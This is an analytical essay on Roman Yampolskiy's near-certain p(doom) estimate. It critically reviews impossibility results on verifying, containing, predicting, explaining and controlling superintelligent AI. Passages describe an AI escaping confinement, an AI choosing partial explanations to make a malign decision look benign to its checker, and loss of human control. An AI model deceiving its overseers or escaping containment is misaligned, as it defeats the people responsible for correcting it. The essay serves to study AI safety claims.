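# Combining AI impossibility results into a single probability of doom

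## The 99.999999 per cent figure and the impossibility results behind it

P(doom) is the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published values run from below 0.01 per cent to near certainty. The best-known of the highest estimates comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and founding director of the University of Louisville's Cyber Security Laboratory. Journalists have reported his p(doom) as 99.9, 99.99 and 99.999999 per cent.

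Yampolskiy has also spent years collecting impossibility results about AI, and he and his co-authors have gathered dozens of them. An impossibility result is a theorem or argument that nobody can do a given task under given assumptions. The tasks here include predicting what an AI will do, explaining why it did it and verifying that it is safe, abilities people would seem to need if they want to control a system more capable than themselves.

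The 99.999999 per cent figure usually appears with the list of impossibility results, but the theorems alone do not give a probability of catastrophe. Somebody has to judge whether each theorem's assumptions hold for the machines that companies will build, and whether losing one means of control would lead to disaster. They then have to combine many such judgements into a single figure, and the result depends heavily on how they combine them.

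### Where the number appears

The version of Yampolskiy's estimate with the most nines comes from a 2024 TechRadar article, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. It put his odds of AI wiping out humanity at 99.999999 per cent, which leaves a one in a hundred million chance of survival. The article gives no time period for the figure, and none of its quotations from Yampolskiy include the number.

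The version of the figure that specifies a time period is less well sourced. In *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*, Altchek reported in Business Insider that Yampolskiy had given the podcaster Lex Fridman a figure of 99.9 per cent within the next hundred years. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, contains no such statement. Fridman says in his introduction that Yampolskiy's p(doom) is "99.99 and many more nines percent". He then asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilisation. Yampolskiy asks for the timeframe, Fridman suggests a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replies without giving a percentage. He compares controlling superintelligence (a system superior to all humans in all domains) to a perpetual motion machine, and says people want a "perpetual safety machine". He interprets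 Fridman's question as asking for the chance that humans will write the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs, and that it will stay free of bugs for a century or more.

Yampolskiy says "99.9" only once in the conversation, about an hour later, when the two men discuss verification. This means proving that software does what its designers intended. He grants that verification can reach 99.9 per cent, and get closer to 100 with exponentially more resources, but says it can never reach 100. His 99.9 is therefore an estimate of how far safety work can get.

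In later interviews the hosts introduce the figure themselves. In a transcript reposted by The Singju Post (2026), Konstantin Kisin of the programme Triggernometry suggests 99 per cent for the sake of argument, and Yampolskiy continues talking about the arms race with China without endorsing or correcting it. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave his figure as 99.99 per cent. These differences are larger than they look because each additional nine cuts the remaining doubt tenfold. Someone who puts the probability at 99.9 per cent has a hundred thousand times as much doubt as someone who puts it at 99.999999 per cent.

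No one seems to have published a calculation of the figure, with any number of nines. Yampolskiy has made two remarks about what the nines mean, but they support different interpretations.

### Two explanations of the nines

In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, Geoff Nielson, who hosts a podcast for the research firm Info-Tech, quoted Yampolskiy a 99.99 per cent chance of doom within a hundred years and asked whether he had missed a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy answered. He explained that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and each time "another nine has to be added logically".

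Yampolskiy gave a different answer on 1 September 2026, when Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, asked whether he had changed his odds of 99 per cent. He said the number "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and compared it to the zero odds people would give of making a perpetual motion device. He added that the nines do not correspond to properties of any model. His general claim is that if people build general superintelligence, they will not be able to control it, and after that it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

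The line about adding nines may be partly a joke, but in the same answer on Digital Disruption, Yampolskiy goes straight on to a short chain of assumptions that sounds much more like what he told Hagens. He assumes that companies are on course to create artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do whatever a human can) and, soon afterwards, superintelligence. He also assumes that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that the chance of a perpetual safety machine is close to zero. He draws his conclusion from these assumptions.

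Still, the choice between the explanations matters because it determines what would change the number. If each nine stands for an independent argument, refuting one argument removes one nine, and a p(doom) of 99.999999 per cent falls to 99.99999, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If the number is a way of writing "impossible", the individual digits have no separate meaning, and the figure depends entirely on whether the impossibility is real. A convincing refutation would then remove the reason for the whole figure, and Yampolskiy would need a fresh estimate from other evidence.

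Nielson also asked why the answer was not 100 per cent. Yampolskiy replied that one of his proofs might contain a mistake that somebody will discover, and that there is a tiny chance people will be sensible enough to stop at advanced AI tools and never build general superintelligence. Taken literally, the 99.999999 per cent figure leaves at most a one in a hundred million chance for both possibilities combined.

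Sources also differ on which outcome the number is the probability of. Fridman asked about the destruction of civilisation, Altchek wrote of human extinction, and Yampolskiy's answer to Hagens is about control. Yampolskiy has distinguished losing control from extinction, telling Fridman that in one possible future humans are safe and alive but no longer in charge, like animals in a zoo.

### The research programme

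Yampolskiy was not always pessimistic about controlling AI. His doctoral work was on the security of online casinos, where poker bots had begun to appear and might collude against human players. In a 2011 paper on what he named AI safety engineering, he proposed that developers formally prove their systems safe. Follow-up work convinced him that proofs would never give complete assurance. He now cites his 2012 paper on confining an AI to a sealed computer environment as a prediction that such an AI will always escape eventually. He told The Great Simplification that it took him almost a decade to give up on control, and that he got there by showing "individual impossibilities" of the tools that control would require.

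Yampolskiy listed those tools for Fridman when they discussed the conditions for lifting a pause on AI development. He would want to be able to explain everything about a system's design and workings, and to predict the intermediate steps it will take as well as its final goal. He would also want some form of control, whether through direct orders, a hybrid arrangement or treating the AI as an ideal adviser. He included verification and a way to communicate without ambiguity, since human language is full of it. The tools depend on one another. Testers of a flight-booking program know which mistakes to look for, such as a departure after the traveller's required arrival date. They cannot list in advance the possible outcomes of a system that does new physics, so Yampolskiy argues that they cannot verify that the outcomes will be harmless.

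Separate papers on these limits came first. In 2021 Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Mario Brcic surveyed results from many fields in a paper later published in ACM Computing Surveys. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the survey covers about 50 impossibility results which "may or may not be relevant to this problem", and that there are not enough researchers to check them all for relevance to AI safety. His remark is a reason not to treat the survey as 50 separate proofs of doom.

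The book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* followed in 2024. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced it under the heading *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. In the announcement, Yampolskiy reports that an extensive literature review found no proof that AI can be safely controlled. He also asserts that no possible design for superintelligence is safe, which is a much stronger claim. Failing to find a proof of safety is some evidence of a problem, but only the stronger claim is about impossibility. The announcement gives no p(doom). It ends with Yampolskiy saying that perfect safety may never arrive but that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", which seems at odds with a 99.999999 per cent probability of doom.

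### What an impossibility theorem does

An example from geometry shows how impossibility theorems work. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. His proof covers all such procedures at once, including those nobody has tried. Starting from a unit length, these instruments can only produce lengths that can be reached by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires the cosine of 20 degrees, a solution of the equation 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. No combination of those operations gives a solution to that equation, so the angle cannot be trisected with these instruments.

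A page of algebra establishes Wantzel's theorem with great certainty, but the theorem has two limits. It applies only to an unmarked straightedge, and Archimedes already knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it. It also applies only to exact trisection. Anyone who can halve angles can get as close as they like, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on adds up to 1/3. For an angle of 60 degrees, the first five terms miss the exact answer by about 0.02 of a degree.

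Both limits carry over to AI. An impossibility theorem applies only if its assumptions hold for the systems people will actually build, just as Wantzel's theorem doesn't apply to a marked ruler. Even if a theorem rules out any guarantee that a failure has probability zero, it may still be possible to make that failure very unlikely.

Perpetual motion, which Yampolskiy uses as a comparison in almost every interview, is a different kind of impossibility. Physicists rule it out because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, and they trust those laws because no experiment has ever contradicted them. Nobody has a comparable record of experiments on superintelligence. Yampolskiy did tell Fridman that he knew of no large language model that people had failed to push into behaviour its developers never intended. That is good evidence that present safeguards can fail, but he needs the theorems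 to show that a safeguard against catastrophe would break some law, as a perpetual motion machine would.

### The rules for combining probabilities

The arithmetic needs only a few rules. The numbers in these examples are invented.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the condition. If people build superintelligence in 600 out of 1,000 equally likely futures, and it causes a catastrophe in 300 of those 600, then the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 50 per cent.

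P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) = 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5

P(superintelligence and catastrophe) = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3

A conjunctive argument is one whose conclusion needs every one of several claims to be true. The probability that they are all true is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If there are three claims, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

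P(all three true) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

P(at least one false) = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271

Two claims are independent if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Multiplying their individual probabilities gives the probability that both are true if and only if they are independent. Tosses of two fair coins are independent, but two people's readings of the same toss are not, because both depend on how the coin landed.

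P(heads on both coins) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

P(both people read heads off one coin) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The conclusion of a disjunctive argument follows if at least one of several claims is true. The probability of that is 1 minus the probability that every claim is false. For two independent claims with a probability of 0.5 each, it is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

P(at least one true, if they are independent) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

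P(at least one true, if they stand or fall together) = 0.5

These rules show what it would take to "keep adding nines". Suppose each person Yampolskiy meets brings a new route to doom, independent of the others and likely enough to give a 90 per cent chance of doom by itself. Each route then cuts the chance of avoiding doom to a tenth of what it was. After eight routes that chance is 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in a hundred million, so p(doom) is exactly 99.999999 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the routes being both independent and very likely. A route with a 50 per cent chance only halves the chance of avoiding doom, so adding one nine takes more than three such routes. If all eight of the 90 per cent routes succeed or fail together, the total stays at 90 per cent.

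The rule for "and" matters here because the explanation Yampolskiy gave Hagens begins with "if". Suppose the probability of doom is 99.999999 per cent if people build superintelligence, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they never build it and humanity is then safe from AI. The unconditional probability of doom is 0.99 × 0.99999999, or just under 99 per cent. To keep all eight nines in the unconditional figure, the chance of a lasting decision not to build would have to be smaller than one in a hundred million. Yampolskiy campaigns for that decision. He told The Great Simplification that he saw positive signs, including leaders of top laboratories who may be open to a pause and a letter from perhaps 1,200 employees asking the government for the means to slow down. The figure makes sense only as a conditional probability, and most reports that repeat it leave out the condition.

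### How the figure compares with other estimates

For years p(doom) was a specialists' term, but that changed in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

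The p(doom) figures that circulated are hard to compare. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a similar list, advises readers to treat each entry as a glimpse of someone's thinking at one moment. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence dislike assigning a p(doom) at all. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions "concerns" about the practice.

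Surveys provide the largest body of answers to a single question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question was how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

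| Whose estimate | Value | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, in TechRadar | 99.999999% | AI wipes out humanity | none given |
| Yampolskiy, in Altchek | 99.9% | human extinction | 100 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Axios | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, in TechRadar | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
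| Hinton, in Axios | 10–20% | "doom", not defined further | none given |
| Yann LeCun, neural network pioneer, in TechRadar | under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none given |
| 1,321 AI researchers, in Kauk | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or similar disempowerment | none given |
| 241 language models, in Kauk | median 10.0%, mean 10.2% | extinction or similar disempowerment | none given |

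The researchers disagree widely, with the middle 90 per cent of their answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. A p(doom) far above the median is therefore not unusual in the field, but one above 99 per cent is. The language models agree much more closely, with the middle 90 per cent between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement adds little evidence. About a fifth of their explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, since the models have probably absorbed what people have already published. More expensive models gave higher figures, rising from 7.0 per cent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2 per cent at the expensive end, but the study does not show why. Hinton, who has given a probability himself, told CNN that anybody who produces such figures "is really just making a wild guess".

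Yampolskiy's estimate is higher than everyone else's partly because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence, which the survey question does not ask respondents to assume. If a researcher answers 5 per cent and thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence is ever built, they can put the risk if it is built at 10 per cent at most. If they think the chance of its being built is only one in ten, that maximum rises to 50 per cent. To answer 5 per cent and still agree with Yampolskiy's 99.999999 per cent, the researcher would have to believe that superintelligence has no more than about a 5 per cent chance of ever being built.

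## What the main impossibility results prove

If Yampolskiy's figure is a way of writing "impossible", as he told Hagens, then it depends entirely on the proofs. His argument rests mainly on five results, each about a tool of control: unverifiability, uncontainability, unpredictability, unexplainability (with the closely related incomprehensibility) and uncontrollability.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, on two uses of the word "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean only "I can't see any way to do that", which is how Yudkowsky admitted he had always used it. Yampolskiy wanted proofs, but his five results vary widely in how close they come to that standard.

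All five are about guarantees that a failure has probability zero. Whether catastrophe follows once a guarantee is gone is a separate question.

### Unverifiability

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, claimed that nobody can verify a mathematical proof, a computer program or the behaviour of an intelligent agent with complete certainty. A verifier, in his terms, is anything that checks a proof step by step from its axioms. It may be a mathematician, the whole mathematical community or a piece of software. His main argument is a regress:

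1. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it.
2. Verifiers make mistakes, so another verifier has to check the checker.
3. That verifier needs checking as well, and so on without end.
4. In practice the chain stops somewhere, typically at a single human being whose brain nobody knows how to verify.
5. Confidence in the proof can therefore climb towards 100 per cent but never reach it.

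A verifier that checks itself does not solve the problem, because an error in it could make it report that it is correct. The same regress applies to software, including AI, because verifying a program amounts to checking a proof about it.

Mistakes are common enough for the point to matter. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and counts of between 2.3 and 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. But the regress also leaves room for a lot of confidence. Suppose that a proof has a one in three chance of containing an error, and that each checker independently catches nine errors out of ten. If four checkers find nothing, the chance that an error remains is about one in 20,000:

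P(error remains) = (1/3 × 0.1⁴) ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.00005

Each further independent checker adds roughly another nine of reliability. Checkers who share a blind spot add much less, so independence matters as much here as it does for routes to doom. Yampolskiy himself writes that probabilistic methods should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

The regress applies to every proof. Yampolskiy includes his own paper, which he says is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". The regress must also apply to very simple programs, yet in *On Controllability of AI* he writes that a program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code and is fully controllable and safe. If the regress doesn't make that program unsafe, it cannot be what makes a superintelligence dangerous.

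He does argue that AI is harder to verify than other software because it learns new behaviour and acts in situations its designers did not foresee. He proposes that more capability means less control, and vice versa, and compares the pair to position and momentum in quantum mechanics. This is plausible, but he does not derive it from the regress.

### Uncontainability and the halting problem

The most precise of the five results is a theorem about computer programs from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. They proved that no algorithm can carry out such a strategy for every program and every input.

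The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for all cases. Suppose a program called `halts` could. Someone could then write a second program that runs `halts` on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "it finishes", the second program loops forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", the second program stops. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so no version of it can always be right.

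Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to the question of harm. In a simplified form of Python, a common programming language, their construction looks like this:

```python
def halt_harm(T, I):
    T(I)             # run any program T on any input I
    harm_humans()    # the computer reaches this line only if T(I) finishes

def halts(T, I):
    return is_harmful(halt_harm, (T, I))
```

The program `T` runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone itself. The only harmful instruction is on the line after it, so `halt_harm` is harmful if and only if `T` halts. If `is_harmful` were correct for every program, the last two lines would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so nobody can write such a function.

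In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that this limit applies to every non-trivial property of what programs do, not only harm. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they ever print a particular word, accept only one password or behave identically to a given other program. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), the survey that Yampolskiy described to Fridman, treats both uncontainability and unverifiability as consequences of Rice's theorem.

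The theorem rules out less than its title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues require the checker to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A checker that only has to stop the harmful ones is easy to write, because it can refuse everything. A more useful version lets a program run only when it has found a proof that the program is safe. This checker must still make mistakes, but they are all false alarms, which block some useful and harmless programs. For a superintelligence, that could mean losing very large benefits, but it would not cause a disaster.

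Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case the error rate is arbitrarily small but still positive. Alfonseca told the technology site Synced (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all".

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

A month after the paper appeared, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied that it did not rule out practical safety work. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about procedures that work for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also design a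 program to be easy to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They argue that methods that can check only restricted programs and inputs would then be useless, because people want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which do not fit within such restrictions.

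Undecidability can affect a single program if that program is general enough, so pointing out that an AI is only one program does not settle whether undecidability results apply to it. The Python interpreter, for example, is one well-understood program, but because it runs whatever code it receives, no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will finish.

In its reply, the Cambridge group (CSER) addresses this assumption by arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Such an AI could still surpass humans at every task they routinely face, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. CSER also notes that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that humans are unpredictable in principle. It concedes that a program that is predictable in principle can still be too complicated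 for anyone to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Whether the assumption holds for real systems depends on how people build them. AI agents already write and run their own code, so it isn't far-fetched. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) traces where a system can lose the guarantee that it will finish. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the length. An agent calls the model in a loop, and it is no longer guaranteed to finish unless that loop is capped too. A counter that shuts down the whole system after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

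Once a system is certain to halt, whether it always behaves acceptably becomes decidable, but checking every possible input may still be hopeless. A network whose input is 1,000 bits long, about as much as a sentence or two of text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10³⁰¹. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, passing each output through a judge, a program that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, but only if somebody can write down what "unacceptable" means, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), therefore slightly overstates the result, because halting makes the question decidable but doesn't guarantee that the system always behaves acceptably.

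Alfonseca and colleagues also use busy beavers to show how hard such questions are in practice. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. They noted that nobody had identified it with certainty even for machines with only five internal states, where the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps and about 40 rival machines remained unresolved. They reasoned that checking a superintelligence must be harder. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record holder as the busy beaver. Solving this one case took decades, which supports their point about difficulty, and the general problem remains undecidable. But finding a busy beaver requires analyzing even the strangest machines of a given size, whereas a developer can choose which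 machine to build.

### What formal verification can establish

Formal verification means proving that a particular program meets a written specification and having a computer check the proof. It can take a great deal of work; the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the original program. Web browsers such as Firefox and Chrome contain cryptographic code that researchers proved correct in a similar way.

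These proofs confirm the Cambridge group's point that Rice's theorem does not stop anyone from verifying particular, useful programs. They also weaken the argument that verification can only cover small niches such as train scheduling, the example Alfonseca and colleagues give. They establish much less about a learned system. A proof of this kind can show, for example, that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. That error has an exact definition, and the instructions that could cause it are in code that people can read. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no one has an exact definition of "harms humans" to test them against. A proof that the software running the model never crashes would not show what the model might persuade somebody to do.

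A proof would also have to account for the world outside the computer, and Yampolskiy quotes a warning from researchers in the field that it may be impossible even to list the relevant features of that environment. Exact guarantees about learned systems exist for simple properties, but nobody knows how to extend them to good conduct. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely a picture is to show a cat. If its last step forces every output into the range from 0 to 1, the output will be in that range whatever the network has learned.

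### Unpredictability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claimed that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
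3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The contradiction appears only if the predictions are close to perfect. A person who correctly predicts 99 decisions out of 100 may still be far less intelligent than the system, since the remaining decision could be the brilliant one. The second step also assumes that the person predicts by thought alone. Someone who runs a copy of the program with the same inputs and random numbers can see its decisions in advance without being clever. This involves no contradiction, though it may be unwise if the copy is dangerous. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They leave open how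 much predictability would be sufficient.

Predicting actions is also different from predicting outcomes. The developers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make next. They did know that it would try to win. In the Elo system for rating chess players, someone rated 800 points above an opponent should take about 99 per cent of the available points:

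expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

A spectator who knows the players' ratings can bet confidently on the result without knowing how the stronger player will win. Yampolskiy accepts this distinction and quotes a description of it from Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, according to which people become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome as the program becomes more intelligent.

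This is less reassuring if people do not know the system's goal, because they can then predict only that it will probably achieve that goal, whatever it is. Yampolskiy argues that even when the goal is known, most ways of reaching a desirable result have bad side effects. A system acting in the world has far more options than a chess program, which can win only by legal moves. He also thinks people can predict that any sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue certain instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims useful for almost any final goal. That prediction is an important part of the case for pessimism, and it requires outcomes to be somewhat predictable. He concludes that AI cannot be 100 per cent safe, but he recommends that people work towards safer AI because they can make some predictions about their designs.

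### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Unexplainability is the claim that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can give an explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a mortgage application rejected by a neural network that uses a hundred facts about the applicant. If the bank reports all hundred facts with their weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the two alone might have led to a different decision.

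Yampolskiy supports the general claim with an argument about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant, so explaining resembles compressing a file without loss. No method can shorten every file. There are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter ones (four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string), so at least one string of three bits has no shorter code of its own. The counting is correct, but it shows only that some strings resist compression, not that an AI's decisions are among them. A system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, though Yampolskiy objects that its decisions would then be worse.

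Yampolskiy's other argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements about numbers can't be proved from a given set of axioms. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations correspond to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that the correspondence need not preserve the meaning of the decision, and this is a serious gap. Any decision a computer has made has at least one complete explanation, the full record of the computation, which someone can check line by line. That record is useless to a person because of its length, which is unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

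A recent theorem addresses length directly. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all be true at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that somebody could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. For an input x and an output y, they prove that

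−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to y, so the first term is small when the AI predicts the right output well. The explanation is |e| characters long, and each character takes at most L bits. C(y|x), a standard measure of complexity, is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI.

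Data compression explains the inequality. Anyone with a faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to encode the right output, y, in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. Suppose the right output takes a million bits to specify from scratch, but only 200,000 bits using the AI's probabilities. A faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that one input then needs about 800,000 bits, or some 114,000 characters of plain English text.

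If the AI's predictions leave 990,000 bits undetermined, as they might when most of the output is random detail, the minimum falls to about 1,400 characters. So the theorem gives a large minimum only where the right answers are complex and the AI still predicts them well. Suzuki and Wang believe that language and images meet both conditions, but they say that nobody can compute the complexity in practice, and they call their belief a hypothesis that future experience will have to support.

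Suzuki and Wang still recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use, and designing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. For safety, those parts might be fairly small. An inspector checking whether a system is planning to deceive its users doesn't need to reproduce every word it could output. Their theorem does not address how accurate a partial explanation can be.

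In one of the new results in their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that an AI can also use partial explanations to deceive. Many simplified explanations are consistent with the same decision. If the AI writes the explanation itself and its interests differ from those of the person checking it, it can pick one that makes a malign decision look benign. The better it understands the checker, the more it can hide. Brcic and Yampolskiy give only a sketch of a proof for this result.

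In his argument for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence's reasons could be too long or too difficult for anyone to understand, given that people hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A strong chess player can understand a queen sacrifice when a computer shows that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, but a superintelligence's reasons for some decisions would very likely be impossible for anyone to follow. People can still check things that they cannot take in as a whole. Mathematicians already rely on computer-checked proofs that no one could read, including one of 200 terabytes that Yampolskiy cites in his work on verification. The software that checks such a proof can be much simpler than whatever found it.

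### Uncontrollability

The broadest of the five claims is that people cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. Yampolskiy separates four kinds of control and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car obeys literally and stops in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because a workout would do them good.

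He sets out to show that none of these can provide both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty. His argument against explicit control is a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" can obey it only by disobeying, so whatever the AI does, there is an order it does not follow, and complete explicit control is impossible. The idea comes from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), which also inspired Gödel's proof.

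The proof is logically valid, but it excludes very little. It shows that no agent can obey every sentence that has the grammatical form of an order. It does not show that an AI would fail to obey "Stop" or "Switch yourself off", and an AI that responded to a self-contradictory order by pointing out the contradiction would not be a threat. Brcic and Yampolskiy make the same criticism more strongly in their survey, where they observe that the proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's attempt to control themselves. By this standard, nobody has ever controlled a soldier or their own behaviour. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the result counter-intuitive and say that researchers need to work out what explicit control assumes.

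Yampolskiy gives arguments but no theorem for the other kinds of control. He says that delegated control leaves the AI in charge by definition. If the AI acts on what people would want after a long period of growth and learning, it serves a future version of humanity whose values present people may find alien. He describes implicit and aligned control as mixtures that trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. He also cites impossibility results from other fields, such as a theorem in control theory that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. He argues that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model it. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that a merely good enough regulator may not need such a model.

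The idea of a trade-off is more persuasive than the paradox. A system that can do more on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that waits for approval at every step is less useful. But a trade-off allows for compromises. Yampolskiy describes an equilibrium where people give up some capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could be very beneficial with only a limited degree of risk. He refuses to settle for it because he thinks partial safety is not enough when the survival of humanity is at stake. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be derived from a theorem about control.

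*Impossibility theorems in AI*, a post on Brcic's website, quotes at length a useful warning about such proofs from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. A proof that no method of a certain type can solve a problem should lead researchers to look for methods outside that type. Lipton worries that people who write these proofs are often careless about whether the type includes every possible approach.

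### How many of the results have proofs

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy has a table of 44 named impossibility results, slightly fewer than the 50 or so that Yampolskiy mentioned to Fridman. One column records whether each result has a proof, and the results are counted by that column below.

| Status in Brcic and Yampolskiy | Number of results | Where the five results and incomprehensibility fall |
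|---|---|---|
| Proven, with no condition noted | 29 | unverifiability, uncontainability |
| Proven under restrictive conditions | 2 | none |
| Proven, but not rigorously | 5 | unpredictability, uncontrollability |
| Not proven | 8 | unexplainability, incomprehensibility |

About two thirds of the results on the list therefore have the authors' unqualified "yes". A few entries need interpretation. Incomprehensibility has two answers, a "no" for Yampolskiy's version and a "yes" for a narrower theorem by another researcher, and the count above uses the "no". Uncontrollability could also go in the second row, because the table lists its proof as valid "under degenerate conditions". Three of the five results without rigorous proofs are new in the survey, which gives proof sketches for them.

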